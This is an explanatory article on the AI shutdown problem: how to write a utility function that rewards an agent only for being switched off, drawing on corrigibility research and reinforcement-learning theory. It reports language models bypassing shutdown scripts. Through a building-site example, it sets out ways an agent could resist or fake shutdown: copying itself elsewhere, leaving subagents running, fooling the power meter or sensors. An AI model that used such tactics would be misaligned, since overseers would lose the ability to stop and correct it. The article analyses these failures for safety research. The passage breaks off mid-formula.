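# Writing a utility function that rewards an AI only for being off

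## What a shutdown utility function is and what it must do

A shutdown utility function is a goal that an artificial agent can best achieve by switching itself off harmlessly and doing nothing else. In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make capable AI systems pursue what their makers intend, it serves as one half of an off-switch. When humans press a button, the agent replaces its ordinary goal with this one. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, gives the standard example of how such a goal goes wrong. Before switching off, an agent that cares only about being off and staying off builds a second machine, which takes over all the matter in the universe so that no remote accident can switch the agent back on.

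### Why a task gives an agent a reason to stay on

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent seldom knows exactly what an action will lead to, so it multiplies each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility. A maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected utility, however small the advantage. Its choice depends only on how the actions' expected utilities compare, so doubling all the numbers or adding seven to each doesn't change its behaviour.

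Suppose a maximiser gets utility 1 if it delivers a cup of coffee and 0 if it doesn't. If it sets off at once, there is a 2% chance that somebody switches it off on the way, and nothing else can go wrong, so its expected utility is 0.98. If it disables its off-switch first, it removes that 2% risk but adds a 1% chance of spilling the coffee, so its expected utility is 0.99. The maximiser therefore disables the switch, even though its utility function assigns no value to survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarises the point as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Conitzer, 2026, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*).

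*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which framed the problem for most later work, argues that an agent maximising almost any utility function has incentives to prevent its own shutdown, because it can achieve higher utility by continuing to run. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's broader thesis of instrumental convergence is that certain sub-goals, including survival, help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

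The step from having a goal to protecting oneself can be disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he doesn't rob banks because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Likewise, an agent with several goals may choose not to protect itself when doing so would conflict with its other goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related conclusion by the philosopher Gallow that, if an agent's desires are randomly selected, "we should not give better than even odds" to its making choices that promote its survival. Both objections concern agents whose goals are mixed or unknown. The argument still holds for the coffee fetcher, which has a single goal that its designers wrote.

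Experiments on current systems provide only limited evidence about the shutdown problem. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews the experiment he considers most comprehensive. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models bypassed the script and kept answering between 88% and 95% of the time. When a team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models how they were supposed to shut down, the resistance disappeared, so unclear instructions seem to explain much of the result. A language model instructed to finish a task is also quite different from the agent in the theory, which maximises a written-down utility function.

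The designers of such a maximiser need to give it the goal of being off once someone presses the button. Programming a routine that halts the agent after the press is not enough if the agent can rewrite its own code. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that the agent still searches for ways to fetch coffee, correctly predicts that the routine will reduce the amount of coffee it fetches, and so deletes the routine. Soares and colleagues think penalties for tampering with the button work little better, because the penalties leave the motive in place and the agent searches for forms of tampering that their definition misses. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

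### A goal and a switch

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, divides the work into two parts. The first is to describe a utility function whose attainable optimum is "suspend safely to disk". An agent optimising this function must not hide a copy of itself to carry on its old goal, or consume the universe to guarantee that the original stays off. The second part is to combine this function with the agent's regular one. The agent must optimise the shutdown function if someone has pressed the switch and the regular function otherwise, and it must have no incentive to cause or prevent the press.

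A switch and a shutdown function are of little use without each other. An agent with a perfect switch but a bad shutdown function lets humans press the button, then starts consuming the matter of the universe. If the shutdown function is perfect but the switch is bad, the agent would shut down correctly once the button was pressed, but it keeps humans from reaching the button.

Most of the work has gone into the switch. Arbital calls this "the switch problem", a subproblem that assumes a satisfactory shutdown utility function, and describes half a dozen proposals for solving it. Arbital's entry on the shutdown function sets out requirements but proposes no function. LessWrong's copy of Yudkowsky's entry, *shutdown problem*, lists two more demanding versions of the whole problem. One requires an agent that positively wants the switch to exist and repairs it when it breaks, and the other requires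 an agent that safely abandons any plans in progress.

### A model in three steps

Soares and colleagues put the problem into a small formal model.

1. The agent takes a first action $a_1$ from a finite set $A_1$.
2. The humans press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes one observation $o$ from a finite set $O$. Some of these observations form a subset called Press, and an observation in Press tells the agent that the humans have pressed the button.
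3. The agent takes a final action $a_2$ from a finite set $A_2$.

For every first action the agent has a probability distribution $p(o; a_1)$ over what it will observe. A single utility function $U(a_1, o, a_2)$ scores the whole sequence, and the agent works backwards. It finds the best final action for each situation it might face, and then picks the first action with the highest expected utility given those later choices:

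$$A_2(a_1,o) = \arg\max_{a_2} U(a_1,o,a_2)$$

$$A_1 = \arg\max_{a_1} \sum_{o} p(o;a_1)\, U(a_1,o,A_2(a_1,o))$$

(The paper uses the same names for the two sets and for the actions chosen from them.) In the second formula, the probability that the humans press the button can depend on the agent's first action, so a maximiser takes that effect into account when choosing the action.

The programmers have a task utility function $U_N$, which is a first attempt at writing down their own goals and which they do not fully trust. They also have a shutdown utility function $U_S$. The obvious way to combine them is to let $U$ equal $U_N$ when the observation lies outside Press and $U_S$ when it lies inside. Soares and colleagues ask five things of the combined function:

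1. If the humans press the button, $U$ must give the agent an incentive to shut down.
2. $U$ must not give it an incentive to prevent the press.
3. $U$ must not give it an incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press.
4. $U$ must give it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise the agent should maximise $U_N$.

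They knew of no function that meets all five. Thorstad later replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request and drops the third demand, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that Carey and Everitt add a demand that the shutdown itself cause no harm. This demand bears most directly on $U_S$, since an agent can obey its button perfectly and still do damage while shutting down.

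The original five say almost nothing about $U_S$, because the model takes it as already written. In the simplest version a predicate $Sh$ holds of exactly those final actions that count as shutting down, and

$$U_S = \begin{cases} c_{\text{high}} & \text{if } Sh(a_2)\\ c_{\text{low}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $c_{\text{high}} > c_{\text{low}}$. All the difficulty of saying what shutdown means has gone into $Sh$, which the model leaves unspecified. The formula also looks only at the final action. An agent that spent its first action building a successor with no off-switch, and then turned itself off on request, would collect the full $c_{\text{high}}$. Soares and colleagues see this and later let $U_S$ depend on the first action as well, but they still don't say what the function is. In a footnote they call the assumption that the programmers have one "unrealistic", and they come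 back to the matter at the end of the paper with the case of an agent that receives the signal halfway through constructing a building.

### What the function itself has to satisfy

Yudkowsky's conditions on $U_S$ exclude systems that are safe only because they are weak, such as a rock, which is off and does nothing else. Arbital therefore requires the function to produce "just switch yourself off and do nothing else" in a generally intelligent agent, one that would make paperclips if its makers had given it a paperclip utility function instead. The agent must consider all its options with its full ability and choose to turn off quietly.

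The other condition is that the function be "omni-safe". In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky asks designers to imagine that their system suddenly knows every fact and can choose any outcome directly. If the code would then do harm, he considers that a bug now. He compares this to NASA discovering that an alignment of four planets would crash its software and blow up a rocket's engines. The engineers would want to fix the software even if no such alignment were due for a century. For a shutdown function, the test means treating every outcome as an available option, including those in which the agent is off and the planet is in ruins, and checking that the harmless shutdown still scores highest. The designer may not assume that the agent would lack the time or means to do anything worse.

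That standard is severe for agents that will never be omnipotent, and Yudkowsky himself regards estimates of what a system can do as a reasonable second line of defence. The severity still seems right for shutdown, because a safe shutdown is what other designs fall back on, and a shutdown function has no further fallback. Yudkowsky advises, for example, that a system that finds itself with powers nobody has vetted should notice that something strange has happened and suspend itself to disk.

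A function that gives every outcome the same utility would not reliably shut an agent down, because it gives the agent no reason to switch itself off. The agent would also have no reason to resist the humans, copy itself or consume anything, but every action ties for the maximum, so maximising utility doesn't determine what it does. A physical machine in the middle of a plan will still do something. According to Arbital, its internal systems would probably continue under their own inertia, and the results might well be coherent and harmful. GreaterWrong's *low impact* describes the same failure in a related problem, where a penalty for side effects stops influencing the agent's choice of action if it reaches its maximum whatever the agent does.

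The two-valued formula above produces the same tie. It distinguishes off from on, but it assigns the same utility to every outcome in which the agent is off. Switching off at once and switching off after flooding the basement both get $c_{\text{high}}$, so the agent has no reason to prefer the first. A usable $U_S$ has to rank different ways of being off, so someone has to specify what makes one way better than another.

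An abort utility function is more ambitious still. It rewards the agent for safely winding down all its earlier plans and actions with little impact, and then, for example, suspending itself to disk with its log files intact. An example on LessWrong shows the difference with an AI that builds self-replicating nanomachines to paint a car pink. With a shutdown function and a working button, the humans can stop the AI, but the nanomachines it has already made may go on painting and copying themselves. An AI with an abort button would have built every nanomachine to self-destruct quietly on a single instruction. The AI has to prepare for this before anyone presses the button, so an abort function also constrains how it pursues its ordinary task. Arbital suggests leaving abort functions aside until someone has a plain shutdown function, which is already difficult.

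A candidate for the plain version can go wrong in four main ways. First, it may reward a false "off". Conitzer notes that an agent whose goal is to press its shutdown button might find a way to press it without shutting down, and then press it repeatedly to be sure. Second, the agent may start other AI systems that continue its work after it stops. Third, it may take drastic measures to turn off or stay off, such as assimilating the universe or, in Conitzer's example, shutting itself down by blowing up the world. Fourth, it may gain a motive to control whether the button is pressed. If being off gives it less utility than the task, it has a motive to block the press. If being off gives it more, Arbital expects it to build a robotic arm and press the button itself or, more worryingly, to try to get the programmers to press it.

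## Choosing the quantity that counts as being off

A utility function has to score something definite, such as an action the agent takes, the reading on a meter or a variable in a model. The designer of a shutdown utility function hopes that the chosen quantity is high only when the agent has really stopped. The literature offers at least nine candidates. Five come from suggestions about what goal to give an agent. Formal models use the other four to mark that an agent has stopped, and a designer could reward any of these too.

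### One request and five responses

Suppose an AI agent runs a building site from a computer in the site office. A button on the computer cuts its power, and the agent can press this button itself. A meter records how much computation the machine does. The site manager asks the agent to shut down, and the agent has five options:

- **A.** It presses the button and powers down.
- **B.** It copies itself to a rented server in another country, then presses the button and powers down.
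- **C.** It starts a program on the crane's own control unit that carries on with the building work, then presses the button and powers down.
- **D.** It disconnects the button from the power supply before pressing it, feeds the meter a false reading, and keeps running.
- **E.** It presses the button and powers down while the crane is holding a load over a footpath.

Only A is a genuine shutdown. An option "passes" on a quantity if, five minutes after the request, that quantity has the value that earns the agent its high payoff.

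### The agent's last action

The two-valued formula of Soares and colleagues assigns $c_{\text{high}}$ if the agent's final action satisfies the predicate $Sh$. Anyone who can see that action can check this. B, C and E pass because the agent ends each of them by pressing the working button, as in A. D fails as long as the designer has not listed "press a disconnected button" as a shutdown action.

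Tests of current language models often score the last action too. *ShutdownMod* (2026) takes a recording of an agent working on a task, cuts it at a chosen point, inserts a shutdown request and records the response. The instructions identify the trusted operator by the fingerprint of a cryptographic key. The agent can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or ask for a check of the operator's signature, after which it still has to respond to the request. This setup is a reasonable way to study whether a model agrees to stop, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that stops with nothing left running from one that stops after launching a background process.

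Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues used a different criterion in the maths-problem experiment described earlier: they counted a model as resisting shutdown if it managed to answer further questions after the warning. A model that agreed to stop and then carried on would count as resisting, whereas a test of its stated choice could miss this false shutdown. However, the criterion covers only the questions in that one session.

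A reader's comment under Arbital's entry on the shutdown utility function proposes scoring a probability instead. The designer writes a routine that switches the power off, and the agent meets its objective when the probability of this routine running exceeds 99.999%. Past that threshold, the agent gains nothing by making the shutdown more certain. But the comment sets no deadline, so an agent that is almost sure to run the routine next year already meets the objective today. It also doesn't specify whose estimate of the probability counts. If it's the agent's own, the agent could meet the objective by changing its estimate.

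Even with a deadline and a reliable estimate, the objective covers only the routine, so B passes. C also passes, because the routine runs on the office computer whether or not the agent has left a program on the crane. The commenter recognizes this problem and adds that an AI "might be able to copy itself to get around this".

### A meter or a button

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest a goal that an agent could check for itself. They expect designers will often want advanced systems to monitor their own computing resources, because a system that knows what it is using can plan its work better. A designer could then give the system the goal of bringing the amount of computation it performs below a threshold. They offer this as a sign that shutdown is easier to articulate than a goal such as human flourishing.

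Somebody still has to decide which machines count as the agent's own. If the goal covers only the office computer, B and C pass, because neither the rented server nor the crane's control unit affects the figure. D passes if the utility function scores the meter's reading, but fails if it scores the calculation the computer actually performs. A low figure also doesn't prove the agent has stopped, since the agent could keep working slowly, just below the threshold.

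If the goal covers every machine on which the agent exists, the result depends on what the agent takes itself to be. Goldstein and Robinson mention in a footnote that an agent with certain views about personal identity might regard splitting into two new agents as a kind of death. Such an agent might think it had shut down just by dividing. They say it would be particularly dangerous for an agent to believe it is identical with all its copies or similar versions, because it might then try to destroy the whole world. A narrower definition of the agent would avoid giving it this incentive, but would let copies keep running.

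Conitzer compares three goals: pressing the shutdown button, being shut down, and pressing the button and thereby being shut down. An agent that only wants to press the button can choose D and go on acting. Conitzer suggests it might acquire a lot of resources to make sure it really has pressed the button. Goldstein and Robinson describe how training could produce this goal by accident. If designers give an AI a large reward every time it presses a shutdown button, it may come to care about the button instead of the shutdown. It would have an incentive to disable the button so that it could press it without being shut down.

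An agent that only wants to be off can't use D, but Conitzer objects that it might choose an undesirable way of shutting itself down, such as blowing up the world. The combined goal is meant to exclude both failures. It does so only if "thereby" refers to the ordinary connection between the button and the power supply. An agent that wired the button to a bomb would also press it and thereby shut itself down, so the designer has to specify the connection as well.

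None of the three goals covers what the agent did before it pressed the button, so B and C satisfy all of them. Conitzer treats this as a separate worry, warning that an AI might "spin off" additional powerful AI systems before trying to shut itself down, for example to ensure that the attempt succeeds. The agent would then have a reason to create these systems even if it had lost all interest in its old task.

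### A state or a length of time

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) score where the agent ends up. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards, and its action in each state determines the probability of each possible next state. The designer labels some states "safe", and the agent can't leave a safe state once it has entered one. In a safe state, the agent might have switched itself off or handed control to humans for the rest of the run.

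If "safe" means only that the office computer is off for good, B, C and E count as safe. Gunter and colleagues give examples of conditions a designer could add. A state might count as safe only if the agent shut down within five minutes of deployment, or only if it shut down without creating remote subagents. The designer could also count only harmless shutdowns, which would exclude E. With all these conditions, the safe states would be just the ones the designer wants. However, the model provides no way to check the subagent condition, and Gunter and colleagues admit that "in practice it may be difficult to quantify the creation of subagents".

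Their main result concerns agents that move to a slightly different environment. Suppose that every policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reaches a safe state in fewer than $N$ steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best reaches one in fewer than $N+1$ steps on average, provided that it doesn't "play dead". An agent plays dead by going to a state that closely resembles a safe one but that it can leave. This is close to option D, which fails because the agent is still running and can leave its state. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create a state where the agent can play dead, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

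Requiring the agent to reach a safe state also doesn't restrict what it does before then. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that, under their definition, an agent can resist shutdown for a time, or even inappropriately influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. Without the five-minute condition, an agent could lock the site manager out of the office for a week, finish the building, then power down, and still count as having shut down.

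Other work measures how long the agent runs. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, represents a whole run as a list of numbers, one for each time step, that record how far the agent achieved its goals in that step. If the button is pressed, the list ends in the word "shutdown". The list

$$\langle 6,\ 2,\ \text{shutdown}\rangle$$

stands for a run in which the agent gets utility 6 in the first step and 2 in the second, and then shuts down in the third. For an agent whose task is to discover facts, the numbers could simply count the facts it discovers in each step.

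Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) makes trajectory length the central quantity. A trajectory is a sequence of alternating states and actions, which Thornley compares to a possible "life" of the agent, and its length is the number of time steps before the agent shuts down. He wants to train agents to have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, rather than reward them for short trajectories. An agent with these preferences would try to do well in whatever time it has, and it wouldn't give anything up to make its shutdown come sooner or later.

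Researchers can measure length exactly in a small artificial world. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to collect coins on grids of up to five squares by five. Each grid has a default number of steps before shutdown and a square that delays shutdown when the agent enters it. In one example the agent has two steps, enough to reach a coin worth 2, and with one extra step it can reach a coin worth 4. To measure how far an agent is neutral about length, the experimenters take the probability of each possible length $l$ and calculate the entropy

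$$-\sum_{l} \Pr(L=l)\,\log_2 \Pr(L=l).$$

An agent that delays shutdown half the time scores 1 in this example, the maximum for two lengths, while one that delays it 90% of the time scores about 0.47. Agents trained with two standard algorithms averaged 0.75 and 0.77 on grids they had not seen in training. A language model that answered written versions of the same choice scored 0.96.

On these grids an agent can move only up, down, left or right. It cannot copy itself or leave a program behind, so its activity ends when the trajectory does. For more capable systems, a post about the experiments, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, suggests giving agents visible ways to affect their trajectory length. An agent could emit a marker that ends its output, ask for more time, or spend resources to stay operational. If the marker determines when the trajectory ends, the designer is again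 scoring the agent's last action.

Thornley's model avoids false shutdowns by assuming that the agent shuts down immediately once the button is pressed and that the run is then over. He notes that advanced agents could resist shutdown by copying themselves to new servers. But the original's trajectory has the same length whether or not a copy exists, so B passes if length is measured for the original alone. C passes too, and an agent with Thornley's pattern of preferences might favour it. If the site agent prefers trajectories that lead to more finished floors, including floors finished after its own shutdown, it will prefer C to A, because the two have the same length and C leads to more floors. Being neutral about length removes a motive for surviving, but the agent can still have a motive to leave something behind that gets the work done.

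### A variable for the shutdown itself

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, build the missing condition into their definition of a shutdown problem. Their framework is a causal model, a set of variables together with rules for how each one depends on others and on chance. The agent's decisions have no such rule until someone specifies the agent's policy. A shutdown problem is a model with one agent and two decisions that contains this chain of influence:

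$$D_1 \dashrightarrow H \dashrightarrow D_2 \dashrightarrow S \dashrightarrow U$$

Each arrow may pass through further variables. The parts are as follows:

- $D_1$ is what the agent decides before the human makes a request.
- $H$ is the human's request, with $H=0$ meaning "shut down".
- $D_2$ is the agent's decision about whether to obey.
- $S$ records whether the agent "(and any subagents)" has shut down, with $S=0$ meaning that they have.
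- $U$ is the human's utility, a real number.

The running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. At $D_1$ it can shape the conversation and so affect whether the person asks it to stop. If the person does ask, the chatbot might open a new chat window and carry on there, in which case $S$ is not 0.

Carey and Everitt separate the decision, $D_2$, from the outcome, $S$, because the two can differ. An agent may decide to obey but be unable to shut down, because at $D_1$ it created subagents that don't take orders. Or it may decide to disobey and shut down anyway, because $H$ consists of somebody pulling the plug. Carey and Everitt call an agent obedient only if $S=0$ is certain to follow when the human requests shutdown, so agreeing to shut down isn't enough.

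On the building site, B fails because the copy is still running. C fails if the program on the crane counts as a subagent, and D fails because the agent itself hasn't stopped. E passes because everything is off, including whatever was holding the load steady. Soares and colleagues describe a half-finished building where an agent might likewise endanger people nearby if it immediately stopped controlling its heavy machinery. Carey and Everitt keep the harm out of $S$ and deal with it through $U$, separately requiring that shutting the agent down not leave the human with negative expected utility.

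### What the easy measurements let through

The table shows which responses pass on each quantity. In every row except the last, "the agent" means the system on the office computer. The row for the designated shutdown state leaves out the extra conditions about subagents and harm.

| Quantity scored | A: power down | B: copy, then power down | C: leave a program, then power down | D: fake it and keep running | E: power down with a load hanging |
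|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final action is a shutdown action | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Power-off routine runs, probability above 99.999% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Compute use below a threshold | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass on the meter's reading, fail on actual use | Pass |
| Button pressed | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Agent off | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
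| Button pressed and agent thereby off | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Agent in a designated shutdown state | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Agent's trajectory has ended | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| $S=0$ | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

A technician in the site office could check most of these quantities in a few minutes, because the button, the power supply and the meter are all there, but the copy and the crane program are elsewhere. Requiring the agent to press the button, cut the power and bring its real compute use to zero rules out D, but B and C still meet all three requirements.

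The agent won't necessarily choose an option that passes. If $U_S$ has only two values, A, B and C tie, and nothing in $U_S$ favours leaving a copy or a program. But the agent can have a reason to leave one before the request, while it is still pursuing $U_N$. Suppose that before any request, the agent can start a building program that nobody will be able to stop. The program adds 1 to $U_N$ if nobody asks for a shutdown, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will, whether or not the program exists. If $U_S$ scores only the final action, starting the program raises expected utility by 0.99 without lowering the agent's score on $U_S$, so a maximiser starts it.

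If $U_S$ scores $S$, the program makes $S=0$ unreachable, so after a request the agent gets $c_{\text{low}}$ instead of $c_{\text{high}}$. The expected loss is $0.01 \times (c_{\text{high}} - c_{\text{low}})$. This gives the agent a reason not to start the program, but it will refrain only if the designer makes $c_{\text{high}} - c_{\text{low}}$ greater than 99.

Finding out the value of $S$ is the harder problem. In Carey and Everitt's model, the modeller writes the rule that sets $S$. On a real building site, a person or a sensor would have to establish whether every subagent had stopped. If the agent's payoff depends on the sensor's report, the agent can gain by fooling the sensor, and D is available again. Carey and Everitt argue that their behavioural approach is easier to test than definitions based on the agent's intentions, because a tester doesn't need access to the agent's internals.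 That helps, but the tester still has to search for anything the agent may have started elsewhere.

Complicated conditions may also be harder to teach. Thornley argues that training can instil simple conditions more easily, and that whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends partly on human preferences. For example, avoiding an early shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resisting, but avoiding it by satisfying the user doesn't. $S$ requires a similar judgement about which leftover processes count as subagents. Training an agent on $S$ may therefore produce a goal further from the intended one than training it on a power reading would, even though $S$ describes the intended goal better.

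The simple quantities are good enough where B and C are impossible, as for an agent that can only move around a grid. A designer could try to make B and C impossible for a more capable agent by confining it to one machine with no outside connection. The shutdown would then be only as reliable as the confinement, and a shutdown function that depends on confinement fails Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, which assumes the agent can bring about any outcome.

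## Rewarding a state in which the agent no longer runs

After defining what counts as being off, a designer still has to make the agent value it. A utility function over outcomes can do this directly by assigning a high number to futures in which the agent has stopped. People who write wills similarly have preferences about a world without them. Reinforcement learning instead trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is a number the agent receives while it runs. A stopped agent receives none, so the designer has to decide what value to assign to the missing rewards.

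### Why an agent may seek or avoid a reward of zero

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent takes an action and receives a reward $r$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise its return:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

An absorbing state is one that the agent can never leave. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes a common convention in which the agent enters an absorbing state when a run ends and receives zero reward from then on, so being off has a value of 0.

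Whether the agent prefers the off state, which is worth 0, depends on the rewards it gets for staying on. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of +0.1 at every step is worth $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$ if the agent runs forever, so it avoids the off state. Subtracting 0.2 from each of these rewards leaves −0.1 per step, which makes running forever worth −1, so the agent tries to reach the off state.

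Subtracting a constant from every reward in an endless run normally leaves behaviour unchanged, because it lowers the value of every option equally. In this example, the reward for being off stays at zero while every other reward drops. If the designer also subtracted 0.2 for every step the agent spent off, being off would be worth −2 and the agent would stay on.

Programmers have accidentally created agents that prolong their runs and agents that end them early. Kostrikov and colleagues studied imitation learning, where a program infers rewards from an expert's demonstrations, and found that common methods implicitly gave the end state a reward of zero. One popular formula for the inferred reward is always positive. When the researchers replaced it with the same positive reward for every action, an agent controlling a simulated hopping robot still reached about a third of the expert's score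 without any demonstrations, because the task rewards keeping the robot hopping. But when a robot arm had to finish a task as quickly as possible, an agent using the positive formula failed completely despite 600 demonstrations. Another formula gives mostly negative rewards early in training, and agents using it often ended their runs early.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two small tasks for detecting them. In both, the agent can keep moving between two states or end the episode early by moving to a third, but one task gives a reward of +1 per step and the other gives −1. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task.

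### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies the same dependence in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers a vast class of possible environments, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. After each action, it receives an observation and a reward, together called a percept.

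The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next percept can add up to less than 1. Some of the programs it uses as hypotheses may stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. A distribution that can fall short in this way is a semimeasure, and the shortfall is the semimeasure loss:

$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h,a)$$

Here $\nu$ is the environment model, $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the agent's action and $e$ is a possible next percept. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to one percept, 0.3 to another and zero to all others, the loss is 0.1. Martin and colleagues interpret this as a 10% chance that the agent dies. If it died, it would receive no percept, and because it chooses each action in response to the percepts it has received, it would never act again.

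Their Theorem 5 shows that death can be described equivalently by adding a death state to the same environment. The agent enters this state with probability $L$, can never leave it, and receives zero reward at every step there. Every policy has the same value in both environments. Histories in which the agent survives have the same probabilities and rewards in both, while histories in which it dies add zero in the new environment and are missing from the old one. An agent with no concept of death therefore behaves as if death had a value of zero.

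The next two theorems concern AIμ, a version of the agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately (Theorem 7). If rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available (Theorem 8). Theorem 8 holds because certain death has value 0 and every way of staying alive has negative value.

Martin and colleagues summarise this as follows: moving the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] turns death from the worst outcome into the best. Strictly, Theorem 8 holds only if every reward is below zero, since an agent that could collect 0 forever while running would have no reason to prefer death. Both theorems also assume that rewards are bounded and that at least one available action has a value other than zero.

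The theorems don't cover deaths that are uncertain or take time to reach. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions. The first safely gives a reward of 1, while the second has a 50% chance of ending the run and otherwise gives a reward of 2. A reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3, so an agent with positive rewards chooses the safe action. But if the risky action's reward were more than 3, the agent would choose that instead. An agent with negative rewards will also stay on if the penalty for getting to the off-switch is large enough. For example, if running carries a penalty of 0.1 a step, which totals 1 at a discount factor of 0.9, and getting to the off-switch carries an immediate penalty of 1.5, the agent stays on.

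Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the missing probability should be interpreted as death. They know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide, since a hypothesis might stop making predictions simply because it is a poor one. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next and assuming the worst. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the worst case is zero forever, which gives the same values as death. If they range from −1 to 0, the worst case is −1 forever, so the agent would avoid the missing probability that Martin and colleagues' agent seeks. A designer can avoid this dispute by adding an explicit off state and choosing its reward.

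### An agent that grows confident of surviving

AIXI, unlike AIμ, has to learn what its environment is like. Theorem 10 compares AIXI's belief in the true, risky environment with its belief in a safe version, in which the percept probabilities are scaled up to add to 1. The ratio of the first belief to the second never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a step on which it might have died.

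Suppose AIXI starts out assigning equal probability to the safe version and to an environment that kills it with probability 0.1 at every step. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment relative to the safe one by 0.9, so after 44 steps it considers the safe version about a hundred times as likely. Only its own death would be evidence for the risky environment, and it can't learn from that.

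Theorem 11 also shows that AIXI's estimate of the chance of dying on its next step tends to zero as it keeps surviving, whatever the true chance. The result requires that the true environment be computable and that its safe version be among AIXI's hypotheses, and it depends on the particular weights AIXI gives its hypotheses. It covers only the actions the agent takes, so an agent that never jumps off a cliff can go on believing that jumping would kill it.

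These results make negative rewards a less dependable way to get an agent to switch off. An agent that presses an unreliable off-button and survives has evidence that the button doesn't work. After enough failures, it may prefer another way of stopping, which could be more destructive. Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might make an agent destroy itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous. But they warn that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

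### Scoring whole histories

Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI so that it no longer needs rewards. Their utility function assigns a number to each history of actions and percepts, whether it ends or goes on forever. If the missing probability means death, the designer has to choose a number for histories that end, and it needn't be zero. For example, a history that ends after $t$ steps could score $0.9^t$ and an endless one 0. The agent would then do best to stop at once, even though it would never receive a reward.

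If the reward for shutting down grows with time, the agent may always have a reason to postpone it. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a single undiscounted reward of $1 - 1/t$ when it first takes a certain action at step $t$. It should take the action eventually, but it always does better by waiting one more step, so no policy is optimal. To guarantee that an optimal policy exists, Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that histories with a long enough shared beginning must have nearly the same utility.

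Their function still scores only the agent's history up to its last percept, so two histories that are identical until shutdown get the same score, even if the building site floods after one and not the other. A utility function over outcomes in the world could rank the shutdown without a flood higher, as Yudkowsky's omnipotence test requires.

### Paying once or paying for every step

A designer could also attach a positive reward to shutdown. The simplest scheme pays a bonus $B$ each time the agent shuts down. If it shuts down immediately and stays off, it gets $B$ once. But if someone keeps restarting it, so that it shuts down every second step, it gets

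$$B\,(1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots) = \frac{B}{1-0.81} \approx 5.26\,B.$$

The bonus therefore gives the agent a reason to get people to restart it.

Giving the agent a smaller reward $b$ for every step it spends off removes its reason to seek restarts. Staying off forever is worth $10b$, while being off every second step is worth only $5.26b$. If $b = B/10$, a permanent shutdown is worth $B$, as before, but the cycle of restarts is worth about half as much. The agent now loses reward when it is restarted, so it may try to prevent restarts instead.

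An agent that plans with a written model doesn't need anybody to deliver these rewards, because its model can include an off state that gives a reward of $b$. For a trained agent, the training program has to credit the rewards to the agent. Kostrikov and colleagues did this to correct the biases they had found. They extended each finished run into the absorbing state and had their program learn a reward for being there. Their agent then learned the robot-arm tasks quickly from human demonstrations.

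They also give a formula for adding up the future payments in advance. If the absorbing state pays $r_{\text{off}}$ a step, its total value at the agent's last action is

$$\frac{\gamma\, r_{\text{off}}}{1-\gamma},$$

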